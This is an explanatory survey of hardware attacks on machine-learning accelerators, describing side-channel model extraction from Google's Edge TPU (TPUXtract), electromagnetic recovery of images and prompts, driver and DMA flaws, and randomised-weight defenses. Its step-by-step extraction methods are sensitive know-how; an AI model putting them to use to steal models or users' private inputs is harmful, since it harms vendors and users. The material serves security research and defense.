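# Hardware security of machine-learning accelerators in phones and cloud data centers

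## What inference chips do and how physical attacks reach them

A machine-learning accelerator is a chip, or a block on a larger chip, built to do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Apple's phones contain one called the Neural Engine. Google runs Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) in its data centers, and many cloud companies rent out Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) for the same work. Much of that work is inference, which means running a finished model on new input, such as a photo or a typed question. Training happens earlier, usually elsewhere, and produces the model's weights, a large set of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and the model architecture (the network's layout, including its layer types and sizes) can run a copy of the model.

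Attackers can target an accelerator's hardware by measuring the chip while it works, disturbing it, rewiring the board around it, or running their own program on it alongside someone else's. The risk depends a good deal on where the chip is. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) contrast data centers, which have money and several layers of security, with "edge" devices such as drones and health monitors, where a model is easier to tamper with and steal.

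### Multiplying matrices and moving weights

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and puts each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. For a batch of inputs, the multiplying and adding amount to multiplying one matrix by another. In *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake describes matrix multiplication as the operation that dominates AI computing.

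Suppose a layer's weight matrix has 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row, and the layer receives two inputs, (1, 2) and (3, 4). For the input (1, 2), the outputs are 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 and 1×6 + 2×8 = 22. The input (3, 4) gives 43 and 50.

Many accelerators compute this sum with a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units through which data moves in fixed steps. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes a scheme for Google's TPU in which each cell first receives one weight and keeps it. Inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right at each step, while running sums move one cell down. The bottom row receives its inputs one step late so that each product is added to the correct sum.

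| Step | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | |
| 3 | | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 6 + 2×8 = **22** |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

The bold numbers are finished outputs, which leave at the bottom edge. The chip reads each weight from memory once and uses it for both inputs. Google's first TPU had 256 by 256 such cells, or 65,536 (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). Its designers chose the layout to save energy, since reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than the arithmetic. The matrix units inside Nvidia's GPUs have a similar structure, except that both matrices stream through the grid.

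That first TPU kept its weights in 8 GiB of memory on the card but outside the chip. The chip fetched them in 64 KiB tiles, each enough to fill the array once, and kept inputs and intermediate results in a 24 MiB on-chip buffer. The host, the server holding the card, sent inputs and instructions over PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in cards. Language models have increased the weight traffic. Peake notes that a chip has to go through every weight in the model to produce a single token (a word or a piece of one), although it can serve many users in the same pass. The weights therefore cross the link between memory and chip repeatedly, which gives an eavesdropper on that link many chances to capture them.

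How exposed the link between chip and memory is depends on the type of memory. In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 designs for protecting accelerators and compared the exposure of each part. An attacker can read or tamper with a server's main memory, which comes in removable modules. An attacker can also probe graphics memory soldered to the board beside the chip, and intercept and replay PCIe traffic. They rate the physical threat as minimal for high-bandwidth memory, which many data-center accelerators carry in stacks integrated with the chip. In phones, the main processor and the accelerator usually share one memory, so an attacker who gains access to it can reach the data of both.

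### Attacks on the hardware and the usual defenses

A side channel is information that leaks through a chip's timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions as it runs. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) explain in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that an attacker can use a trace, which is a recording of power use over time, to see where one layer of a network ends and the next begins. The attacker does not need to break any software to do this.

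Fault injection deliberately causes a hardware error. For instance, briefly disturbing the supply voltage can make a processor skip the check that prevents anyone from copying its firmware.

Interposition means putting a circuit into the path between two components to read or alter the data passing between them. In the Hermes attack of 2021, an example of interposition, attackers with physical access to a GPU could extract entire models because the PCIe traffic was unencrypted, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025).

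The obvious defense against probes and interposers is memory encryption. The chip encrypts data before sending it to external memory and decrypts it on return, so a thief who reads a protected server's memory finds only ciphertext. However, an attacker can still change the ciphertext or replace it with an old copy. To detect this, the chip must also store a cryptographic checksum with each block, which exposes tampering, and a counter, which exposes replay.

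This protection slows the system down. Processors usually encrypt in blocks of 64 bytes, while accelerators move kilobytes or megabytes at once, so the two have to reconcile their records. When Wang and colleagues simulated language models of 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, the extra work lengthened the start-up phase by 48 to 73 percent and text generation by 40 to 45 percent. The simulation covered only one arrangement, but its results help explain why a designer might leave the protection out.

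A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area intended to keep code and data secret even from the machine's administrator. For example, a hospital could run a diagnostic model inside a TEE on a rented server, and the cloud company should be unable to read the scans. The industry calls this confidential computing. TEEs mainly defend against hostile software. Oesch and colleagues point to two older attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, which broke the TEEs of Arm and Intel processors by misusing the chips' power management to cause faults. Both results apply to particular implementations, but they show that a TEE's isolation can fail when someone interferes with the processor's voltage or clock.

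Attestation is a signed statement by hardware of what it is and what software it runs. A model's owner can use it to release the decryption key only to a device that has proved it is in an approved state. The signature can be trusted only if the signing key is safe, which depends on the root of trust, the hardware component and keys that all later security checks rely on. In Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU, the root of trust is a key stored in the chip's read-only memory.

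Attestation is still far from universal. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 44 accelerators researchers had used to build or simulate TEEs did not support it. The sample includes old gaming cards such as Nvidia's GTX 580, so the figure describes the hardware in academic prototypes better than the hardware cloud customers rent in 2026.

### Design features that attract attackers

Accelerators are fast and energy-efficient because their designers removed much of what makes an ordinary processor flexible, but some of those decisions also help attackers.

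The first TPU had no caches, out-of-order execution or multithreading. These features speed up a processor on average but make its timing vary, and Google needed a dependable response time. The driver compiled a model on first use and kept the result for later runs. *Evolution, Challenges, and Optimization in Computer Architecture* (2024) notes that a TPU takes the same time for all inputs of a given size, whatever their values. This closes one side channel, because the running time reveals nothing about the data. However, it helps an attacker who measures power or emissions, because the same operation occurs at the same point in every run. The attacker can therefore line up many traces and average out the noise. Attacks of this kind have recovered models from the emissions of Google's Edge TPU, a small relative of the data-center chip.

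Mohammadi and colleagues list varying input sizes, compiler optimizations and hardware scheduling as sources of noise, especially on machines with many users. A camera that runs one model all day is therefore a much easier target than a busy server.

Designers can add some randomness to the computation. Shuffling randomizes the order of operations, but later attacks recovered the order from the traces. Masking splits every secret number into random parts and has the chip compute on the parts, so that measuring one part reveals nothing about the number. Masked designs for neural networks have had around five times the combined chip area and delay of unmasked ones. Oesch and colleagues want researchers to evaluate a method with less overhead, in which the device renumbers and rescales the neurons in a layer every time it starts and adjusts the next layer so that the changes cancel. The output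 stays the same, but the numbers an attacker measures differ. They concede that this method is weaker than masking and that an attacker can still take many measurements between starts.

Inference tolerates low-precision numbers, so engineers usually convert trained weights into short integers, often of 8 bits. An 8-bit multiplication can take a sixth of the energy of a 16-bit floating-point one, according to Jouppi and colleagues. But an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so an attacker with good power traces can try them all, predict the chip's power use for each, and keep the value that fits the traces best. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, and a 32-bit weight has about 4.3 billion.

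An attacker who can recover weights one at a time needs 256 million guesses for a million 8-bit weights, which a laptop can manage. Guessing them all jointly would take 256 to the power of one million guesses. Nvidia's recent GPUs also handle 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values each. Isolating a single weight is difficult because thousands of cells in a large array may switch at once, and each weight then contributes only a tiny part of the signal.

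Inference chips also concentrate valuable models in one place. The first TPU's 8 GiB weight memory could hold many models at once, and inference never changes their weights, so a stolen copy stays useful for as long as the model is in service. Mohammadi and colleagues cite estimates that training models such as GPT-4 costs more than $100 million, which a thief avoids paying. Stolen weights also help an attacker target other devices. Someone who has extracted the model from one device can work out in private which inputs fool it, and those inputs will probably fool every device that runs the same model.

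An attacker can also use an accelerator to reach the rest of the computer. Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write the host's memory without going through the main processor, and an accelerator would be slow without it. A component called an IOMMU (Apple's version is DART) limits which parts of memory the device may access. The accelerator takes its instructions from a driver, part of which runs in the kernel, the most privileged layer of the operating system. An attacker can therefore try to make the accelerator access memory that belongs to someone else, or look for a bug in the driver. Driver bugs are not rare. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024) cites a count of seven previously unknown Android flaws that attackers were exploiting in 2021, five of them in GPU drivers.

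In a confused deputy attack, a program without privileges gets a privileged component to act for it. Danduri and Machiry (2026), in *Speed Kills*, examined accelerators from Google, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud division and four other vendors, and found the attack feasible on six of the seven. They estimate that the problem affects more than 100 million devices. They attribute it to the fact that an accelerator works outside the operating system's restrictions and has little information about which memory belongs to the kernel and which to an application.

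In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated the control interface of NVDLA, an accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. Of the 31 requests they sent, the interface passed 30 on to the units inside, including units that handle memory transfers, without checking whether the sender was authorized to make them. The remaining request went to an address that no unit uses. Whether anyone could exploit this depends on the chip around the accelerator, which may filter requests before they arrive. The researchers limit their conclusion to the interface.

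Attackers can also exploit the sharing of a chip between programs. A phone typically has one neural engine for the camera and all the apps, and a cloud GPU may serve several customers in turn. If the hardware does not clear one program's data before running the next, some of it remains. A flaw known as LeftoverLocals let one program read what another had left in a GPU's local memory, including text that users had typed to a language model. Even if the data is cleared, delays when a GPU switches between programs can reveal the dimensions of another program's neural network. Apple's isolation design for the Neural Engine is one attempt to keep programs apart.

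Vendors publish little about how their accelerators work inside. This secrecy slows attackers down. Danduri and Machiry, for example, first had to build a tool, with help from a language model, to extract the facts they needed about each chip. But an attacker has to do this work only once, and in the meantime few outsiders are looking for flaws on the public's behalf. NCC Group similarly complains that closed AI products leave less room for independent audits. NVDLA's design is public, so Hasan and colleagues could identify the exact line that accepts every request.

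### Who can get at the chip

In the spring of 2024, Google commissioned NCC Group, a security consultancy, to compare the risks of running AI on personal devices and in the cloud. Running a model on the device keeps sensitive data off the network and works without a connection. But it also means the device holds assets that a provider would otherwise guard, such as the model's weights and the user's prompt history. A phone must then defend itself against side-channel attacks such as power analysis, with fewer resources than a central service has. NCC Group saw shared GPUs and dense connections between servers as the main differences in the cloud, and both give an attacker more places to start.

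Software can reach the accelerator in a phone as well as in a server. NCC Group's review of published research, which reasoned from GPUs to other accelerators by analogy, supposed that an attacker who targeted the GPU first would need physical access, except perhaps in data centers. But the review itself included a flaw in the driver for Arm's Mali GPU that let an ordinary program take over a phone's kernel, and *Speed Kills* has since shown that such routes are common. Physical possession adds time and the ability to take measurements.

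For on-device AI, the report lists only two kinds of attacker, malware developers and users who want to change how a model behaves, which is too few for a subject that includes servers and second-hand parts. Oesch and colleagues instead sort attackers by ability, from people who can only send inputs, to people who control software, to people who hold the device, to laboratories that can open the chip's package. They add that a security claim should state the attacker's budget in measurements, time, equipment and captured devices. Ability and budget depend largely on the attacker's position, and five positions matter for accelerators.

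The device's owner has the best access of any attacker. Owners can run the model as often as they like on inputs of their choice, leave a probe in place for weeks, and buy a second unit if the first one breaks. They may want the vendor's weights, features the vendor has locked, or a model without its filters, but they have no reason to steal their own data. NCC Group expected some users to try to disable the filters in models on their devices. A competitor who buys the product in a shop is in the same position.

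Someone who steals or seizes a device (NCC Group mentions both thieves and law enforcement) wants the user's data, including the stored prompts, photos and messages that make an assistant useful. The more an assistant is allowed to read, the more data is at risk. But the device is probably locked, the attacker has only one, and a failed attempt may destroy the evidence. An attack that needs thousands of runs on chosen inputs is of little use against a locked phone.

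A data-center insider is a technician, a contractor or the cloud operator itself. Such an insider can gain more than someone attacking a phone, since a server may hold the weights of a leading model and the conversations of very many people. But access is harder to get and easier to notice, because insiders work among cameras and colleagues and a missing server leaves a gap in a rack. Cloud companies take the possibility seriously. Google, for example, says its Titanium security hardware helps protect the physical attack surface of its systems. The operator is a particular problem for customers because it hires the guards and controls the building. Confidential computing exists largely so that customers don't have to trust the operator.

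A co-tenant is another user or program on the same chip or machine, either a fellow customer in the cloud or an app on a phone. Co-tenants may try to steal a neighbor's weights or inputs through timing and leftover data, or to take control of the host, usually through a driver bug. They never touch the hardware, but their software can still trigger some physical faults, as CLKSCREW and Plundervolt did.

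Researchers have studied some of these aims more than others. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on attacks and defenses for models that run on the user's device. Model theft, which vendors have an obvious interest in preventing, is the subject of about a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defense papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers cover inputs crafted to fool a model, but the review found no defense papers on this problem.

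Buyers of used hardware are the last potential attackers in a chip's life. They can do whatever they like to a card, and one bought at auction may be cheap enough that they don't mind ruining it. They may want to unlock functions that the manufacturer disabled in order to sell the same silicon at different prices, or to recover data and keys that an earlier user failed to erase. The guards and contracts at the first owner's site no longer protect the card, so the manufacturer can rely only on what it built into the chip before the first sale and on any online check that the card still has to pass.

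## Google's Edge TPU: recovering a model from electromagnetic emissions

The Edge TPU is a small accelerator that Google designed to run trained models inside cameras, sensors and other devices. It performs up to 4 trillion operations a second on about 2 watts. Google has used it in the Pixel 4 phone and its Coral products (Seshadri, 2021, *An Evaluation of Edge TPU Accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks*).

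Coral is a range of boards and plug-in modules for developers that anyone can buy. The Coral Dev Board is a single-board computer with a removable module that holds the Edge TPU, a main processor, memory, storage and Wi-Fi. A company can develop a product on this board and then mount the same module on its own circuit board. An attacker who wants to copy the model in a rival's camera can buy the camera and a Dev Board with the same chip, then practice on the board for as long as needed.

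Google has not published the Edge TPU's instruction set or internal design. Developers give Google's compiler a model that uses 8-bit numbers, and the compiler produces a file for the chip. In December 2024, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues at North Carolina State University showed in *TPUXtract* (2025) that they could still recover the architecture of models running on a Dev Board by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. They describe it as the first attack to steal a model's architecture from the Edge TPU.

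The attacker holds the device while the model runs, feeds it random inputs of the right size and can run other models on the same hardware. The attacker need not see the model's answers or know anything about its training. These assumptions fit a device's owner or a competitor much better than a thief with a locked phone. In a press release that AlphaGalileo distributed, Ashley Kurian says the attacker also needs a second device with the same specifications.

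### How the attack finds a layer

When a chip's circuits switch, the current in the chip changes, and so does the magnetic field it creates. A small coil held over the chip converts this changing field into a voltage, which an oscilloscope records as a trace. The researchers removed the fan and heat sink to bring the coil closer, then used a motorized table to move the coil across the chip and find where the signal was strongest.

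The scan also revealed the chip's clock frequency, 500 MHz, which Google had not disclosed. This frequency is consistent with the advertised speed. If the chip has a 64 by 64 grid of multiply-and-add units, as earlier research supposed, its 4,096 units would each do two operations per cycle, for a total of about 4.1 trillion operations per second.

The signal in a trace is faint at first, while the system converts the input to 8-bit numbers, and rises sharply when the first layer begins. The researchers discard everything before this rise. The rest of the trace contains all the layers in order, but the attacker does not know what each layer does or where it ends.

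To identify a layer, the attack compares the victim's trace with templates, which are traces of layers whose settings the attacker knows. The measure of similarity is Pearson's correlation coefficient. For a template a and an equally long piece b of the victim's trace, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

where ā and b̄ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly.

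Suppose a template consists of the three readings 1, 3, 2, and the victim's trace reads 4, 2, 6, 4, 3. The template's correlation with the trace is −0.5 at the first position (4, 2, 6), 1 at the second (2, 6, 4) and about −0.65 at the third (6, 4, 3), so the template fits best at the second. The victim's readings there are twice as large as the template's, but correlation doesn't depend on overall signal strength, so a slightly stronger signal on one device doesn't affect the match.

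The attack repeats this for every template and every starting position. The template with the highest correlation identifies the layer's settings, and the starting position of that match shows where the layer begins.

The team's templates covered four types of layer. A convolution slides small windows of weights, called filters, across an image. Its settings include the number of filters, their width (the kernel size), how far they move at each step (the stride) and how the image's edges are treated (the padding). A depthwise convolution does the same, but with a separate filter for each channel. A channel is one of the grids of numbers that make up the layer's input, such as the red values in a photo. Pooling shrinks an image by replacing each window with its largest or average value. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input.

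| Layer type | Settings the attack tries | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 9 filter counts × 6 kernel sizes × 2 strides × 2 paddings × 2 activation functions | 432 |
| Depthwise convolution | 6 kernel sizes × 2 strides × 2 paddings × 2 activation functions | 48 |
| Pooling | 6 window sizes × 2 strides × 2 paddings × 2 types | 48 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 sizes × 5 activation functions | 5,000 |

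That makes 5,528 candidates per layer, compared with a few hundred at most in earlier attacks. But the filter counts on the list are all powers of two, from 8 to 2,048, so an attacker who suspects a layer has 24 filters has to add that option and spend more time.

### Why it goes one layer at a time

An attacker can record templates for the first layer once and reuse them for every victim. This doesn't work for the second layer, because a layer's emissions depend on the size of its input as well as on its own settings. Kurian and colleagues show this with two small networks that have identical pooling layers. The convolution before the pooling layer has 8 filters in one network and 32 in the other. Each filter produces one channel, so the pooling layer in the 32-filter network processes four times as much data, and its trace looks very different.

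A complete library for the second layer would therefore need 5,528 templates for each of the 5,528 possible first layers, or about 30.6 million. Earlier attacks avoided this problem by training a classifier on traces from a limited set of networks, but the classifier could identify only those networks.

TPUXtract builds its templates during the attack. It first runs a model for each candidate first layer and picks the layer whose trace best matches the start of the victim's. It then builds new models that all begin with that layer and differ only in the second. This gives the second layer input of the right size, so its trace can be compared with the victim's. For MobileNet V1, an image classifier made for phones, the best match for the first layer was a convolution with 8 filters, each 3 pixels wide and moving 2 pixels at a time. The second layer was a depthwise convolution of the same width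 that moves 1 pixel at a time. TPUXtract repeats the process for each later layer until the remaining trace is too short to contain another.

Recovering a network one layer at a time greatly reduces the work. A network with 10 layers and 1,000 candidate settings for each layer has 1,000^10, or 10^30, possible configurations. An attacker who settles each layer before moving to the next needs only 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 trials. The researchers needed a little under two seconds to make each template, so 10,000 would take about five hours. At the same speed, 10^30 would take more than a trillion times the age of the universe.

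With the full list of 5,528 candidates, each layer took about three hours, nearly all of it spent making templates. MobileNet V1, which has 28 layers by the researchers' count, would take three and a half days. ResNet-50 and MobileNet V3, with 75 layers each, would take more than nine days, and Inception V3, with 95, about twelve. The largest model tested, with 242 layers, would take a month. An attacker could shorten this by trying likely candidates first, since a network rarely starts with a pooling layer, for example. Several boards could also share the work, because the templates for one layer do not depend on each other.

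The attack used professional laboratory equipment, including a probe station, a high-end oscilloscope and a device that starts the recording when it detects a pattern in the signal. The need for such equipment would deter most hobbyists, but probably not a company that wants a competitor's design.

### What the 99.91 percent measures

Kurian and colleagues tested their attack on 18 models that Google offers for the Edge TPU. The models classify images, find objects, separate objects from the background or track the position of a person's body. The attack's average accuracy was 99.91 percent.

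The researchers measured error by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the recovered list of settings into the correct one, then dividing by the length of the list. In MobileNet V2 they got one of 308 settings wrong, an error of about 0.3 percent, by reading a fully connected layer with 965 outputs as one with 963. They recovered the settings of 14 of the 18 models, including MobileNet V3 and Inception V3, without error. ResNet-50 had the lowest accuracy, 99.4 percent.

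The figure does not measure how well a copy would perform, and it leaves out some of the connections between layers. Of the 18 models, 17 contain branches, where one layer's output skips ahead and is combined with other data at a later layer. An "add" layer sums the two sets of numbers, while a "concatenate" layer puts them side by side. Both leave a recognizable pattern in the trace. One of the two inputs comes from the layer just before the add or concatenate layer, but an attacker cannot tell from the trace where the other comes from.

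The team found a way to identify which earlier layers feed into an add layer. If the attacker sets the weights of both input layers to zero, the add layer sums only zeros and its emissions become weaker. The attacker can therefore zero the weights of earlier layers one by one until the emissions weaken. However, this requires changing the victim's model. The researchers suggested fault injection and carefully chosen inputs as possible ways to do this but did not try them on the Edge TPU. The method fails for concatenate layers, because moving zeros produces much the same emissions as moving other numbers.

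In the accuracy tests, the researchers assumed that the attacker guesses these connections correctly. This is reasonable for a famous network such as ResNet-50, whose shortcuts follow a regular pattern, but much less so for an unusual private design, which is the kind most worth stealing. A wrong guess does not affect the recovery of later layers, because they still produce the same traces.

The researchers could also program a pin on the Dev Board to signal the start of each inference. A finished camera may offer no such signal, in which case an attacker would have to find the start from the emissions alone.

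The researchers reported the weakness to Google. Six Google employees gave them feedback, and a Google program for academic researchers paid for part of the work. The researchers suggest inserting dummy operations, changing the order of layers between runs, or having the chip do unrelated work at the same time as possible defenses, but they did not test any of these.

### Architecture without weights

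TPUXtract recovers a network's settings but not its weights, and the paper lists the missing weights as its first limitation. A network with the right architecture and random weights produces random answers, so the attacker still has to obtain the weights or train new ones. NC State's publicity piece, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, is less careful about this. It quotes Aydin Aysu, one of the researchers, as saying that the team used the architecture to recreate the working model "or a very close surrogate".

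The architecture is still useful to someone copying the model. A developer may have to train and discard many designs to find one that is accurate enough and fast enough on a 2-watt chip. With the architecture in hand, they can skip this search and train the same design on other data. The resulting model will not be identical, but it may be similar enough to help an attacker find inputs that fool the original.

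Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker recover the weights. To recover a weight from a trace, an attacker must know which multiplication the chip is performing at each moment, which depends on the sizes and order of the layers. Researchers who extracted weights from Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, another small accelerator, assumed that they already knew the architecture. An attack like TPUXtract could reveal it. Other researchers had already recovered weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards.

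How much a vendor loses depends on how secret the architecture was. Every network the researchers tested has a published design. A company that trains MobileNet V2 on its own photos of defective machine parts loses little if someone learns which network it uses, because its investment is in the photos and the weights. A company that spent a year developing its own design has more to lose.

### Recovering what the chip sees

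The chip's emissions also depend on its input, which may be a patient's scan or a photo of someone's face. *I Know What You See* (2018) describes an early attack that recovered inputs from an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The researchers measured the chip's power use while it ran a network that classified handwritten digits. An attacker with only these measurements could separate the digit from the background. An attacker who had first studied how power use varied with pixel brightness could recover more detail. Up to 89 percent of the recovered digits were recognizable.

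In April 2026, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany presented *Leaking at the Edge*, which extended input recovery to the Edge TPU. They built a setup to record the chip's emissions at high resolution during inference. They used a profiled attack, in which the attacker first records traces for known images to learn how the emissions relate to the picture. They then used a generative neural network to turn traces into pictures, and designed their own loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct one during training. The attack reconstructed images from several network architectures running on the chip.

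The same group's experiments with FPGAs show how accurate such attacks can be. In *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, Meyers reports that up to 96 percent of the recovered images and sounds were recognizable, each from a single trace. Needing only one trace matters because a person usually walks past a camera once, so the attacker can't average traces from thousands of runs on the same input, as they could with a stolen model. The attack also worked on a different unit from the one used for practice, and did not depend on the network's particular weights.

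These numbers do not apply directly to the Edge TPU. The FPGA attacks described in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) used sensors built as circuits on the FPGA itself, which detected small changes in the supply voltage. When several customers share an FPGA, one of them can install such sensors remotely. Nobody can add a circuit to an Edge TPU, so the attacker has to hold a probe over it.

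The probe also has to be in place while the chip processes the picture, so someone who steals a camera cannot use its emissions to recover faces it processed earlier. The attack suits people with access to a device that others continue to use, such as a repair technician or an employee of a clinic that has a scanner. Some of the detail in a reconstruction may also come from the generative network's training rather than from the trace, because a network trained on faces tends to produce faces.

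Many attackers would be satisfied with learning one private attribute of the input, such as whether a scan shows a tumor, without recovering the image. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) describes an attack that predicts such an attribute directly from the emissions. The attacker trains the predictor on traces from a device running known inputs, each labeled with the attribute.

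Text is also at risk on other small devices. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026) describes an attack that uses electromagnetic traces to predict a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers that summarizes the text processed so far. A second model then turns these numbers back into a prompt. When the user had asked for the words "hello pregnancy", the attack produced a request to repeat "hello pregnancy" verbatim. When the word was "influenza", it recovered only "influen". Over 1,024 prompts, the recovered text had an average similarity in meaning of 0.82 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

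That score probably overstates how well the attack works. All the test prompts asked the model to say "hello" and one other word, so a recovered prompt could resemble the original fairly closely and still have the secret word wrong. Real prompts are longer and far more varied. However, the researchers had not trained the recovery model on this phrasing, so it was not simply reproducing a memorized sentence.

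### Masking and shuffling

Cryptographers have dealt with side channels since the 1990s, and their standard defenses are masking and shuffling. Masking splits a secret number into random parts called shares. For example, if a weight is 77 and the chip keeps only the remainder after dividing by 256, it could draw the random number 200 and store the weight as the shares 200 and 133. These add up to 333, which leaves a remainder of 77.

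The chip can multiply the shares separately. For an input of 3, the first share gives 600, which leaves a remainder of 88 when divided by 256, and the second gives 399, which leaves 143. The remainders add up to 231, which is 3 × 77. The chip draws a new random number for each inference, so the attacker has to measure both shares and combine them, which takes many more traces when the signal is noisy.

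Sums and multiplications by an ordinary number are easy to compute on shares, but activation functions are not. Replacing a negative value with zero depends on the sign of the sum, which neither share contains. Masked accelerators such as the research design MaskedNet have special circuits for such steps.

With shuffling, a multiplication can happen at any of 16 moments, so an attacker who looks at one fixed moment will catch it in only one run out of 16. But the attacker can add up the signal from all 16 moments, so shuffling mainly delays an attack.

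Neither method is available to someone who already has an Edge TPU. Dubey and Aysu (2025), in *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI*, explain that nobody can add masking circuits to a finished chip, and that Google's compiler turns a model directly into an executable file without showing the instructions a developer would have to shuffle. The same restrictions block several of the defenses suggested in the TPUXtract paper. A developer controls only the neural network, so Dubey and Aysu put the randomness there. The 2026 revision of their work is titled *No TPU Left Behind*.

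### Randomly chosen weights

The scheme works because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data give different weights but often similar accuracy, so a developer can keep several versions of the weights and use a randomly chosen one for each inference. An attacker who averages thousands of traces then mixes measurements of different weights.

Choosing a version of each layer at random gives many more possibilities than choosing a whole model at random, which gives only as many as there are models. With two versions of each layer, a two-layer network has 4 combinations and a six-layer network has 64.

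However, layers from separately trained models do not work together, because each layer was trained on the output of its own predecessor. Dubey and Aysu therefore train all the versions jointly. For each training example, the program picks a random version of every layer, computes the answer and adjusts only those versions. Over time, every version becomes compatible with all the others. The revised scheme also penalizes versions of the same layer for being too similar.

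The next problem was to make a random choice on a chip that has no "if" instruction. The chip does have the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For two options x and y and a random number r that is either +1 or −1, the network computes

ReLU(r) × x + ReLU(−r) × y

This expression equals x when r = +1, since it becomes 1 × x + 0 × y, and equals y when r = −1. In the revised scheme, the chip runs every version of a layer in random order, and a selector passes only one result to the next layer.

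To measure what still leaks, the researchers used a standard statistical test. They recorded one set of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, and compared the two at each point in time:

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

Here μ is the average signal in each set, σ² its variance and N the number of traces. A score above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as evidence that the emissions depend on the data.

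The defense increases the denominator of this fraction. Suppose that, for the fixed input, one version of the weights produces a signal of 10 and the other a signal of 14. Switching randomly between them adds a variance of (14 − 10)²/4 = 4. The difference between the averages stays about the same, so the score falls. Versions that differ more from each other protect better, because they add more variance. If the two signals were 8 apart instead of 4, the added variance would be 16.

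For V versions whose weights are at least a distance d apart, the revised paper derives an upper limit:

t ≤ t₁ / √(((V − 1)/V) × c × d² + 1)

where t₁ is the score of the unprotected network and c is a constant that the developer finds with two measurements. The term (V − 1)/V is 1/2 for two versions, 7/8 for eight, and never reaches 1. Suppose two versions cut the score in half. Then c × d² must be 6, and eight versions at the same distance would cut the score by a factor of 2.5. Even an unlimited number would not get past 2.65. Extra versions thus bring little, and in a small layer they also crowd together, which reduces d.

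### What the protection costs and what still leaks

The 2025 experiments used small networks that read handwritten digits. Turning on the random choice roughly halved the scores. Choosing a version for each layer lowered the networks' accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, at worst from 97.35 to 95.89 percent. Choosing a whole model at a time lowered it by less than 0.8 points.

If every layer has two versions, the scheme also requires the chip to store twice as many weights and do about twice as much arithmetic, half of which it throws away. That is a considerable drawback on a device bought for its speed and low power use. The developer must also retrain the model, so the scheme cannot protect a finished model as it stands.

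The revised version includes tests on larger networks, each with 20,000 traces. In the formula, the score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so an attacker can make up for a halved score by collecting four times as many traces. The last column of the table applies this rule to the researchers' results.

| Network and layer | Score without defense | Score with defense | Traces needed for the old score |
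|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, convolution 1 | 207 | 186 | 1.2 times as many |
| convolution 2 | 542 | 280 | 3.7 times |
| convolution 3 | 461 | 184 | 6.3 times |
| convolution 4 | 318 | 178 | 3.2 times |
| fully connected layers | 272 | 20 | 185 times |
| EfficientNet, convolution 1 | 511 | 146 | 12 times |
| convolution 2 | 285 | 146 | 3.8 times |

The small classifier had two versions of every layer with weights, while EfficientNet, a much larger image classifier, had three versions of only its first two layers. Three later layers of EfficientNet also leaked less, although they were unprotected themselves, because their inputs now varied from run to run.

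All the scores remain far above 4.5. The test shows only that the traces depend on the data, and an attacker needs much more than that to recover a weight. The scheme makes the attack harder, but a fourfold increase in attack time will not deter an owner who can leave a probe in place for weeks. The researchers concede that the scheme may be weaker than defenses built into the hardware.

The first layer of the small classifier hardly improved because it processes the raw input, and a fixed picture stays the same whichever weights the chip applies to it. This makes it less likely that the scheme will also stop input recovery of the kind shown in Karlsruhe. EfficientNet's first layer did better, but its score was still 146.

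The architecture also remains visible. To line up their traces, the researchers located each layer using the layer-finding rules from TPUXtract and by matching templates against the recordings. An attacker could do the same and would see each protected layer two or three times in a row.

Finally, the program that runs the model sends the random numbers to the accelerator along with the input. An attacker who controls that program, as the owner of a device might, could send the same numbers every time. Dubey and Aysu did this in one experiment to test the defense without randomness. The added operations still made the traces somewhat noisier, but the scores were about twice as high as with randomness.

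## Nvidia's Jetson and Intel's matrix unit: recovering weights and training data

An attacker copying the architecture of MobileNet V2 from an Edge TPU has to find 308 settings, each of which affects a long stretch of the trace. Weights are much harder to recover because an image classifier typically has millions of them, and each one affects the emissions only while the chip is multiplying by it, alongside many other multiplications.

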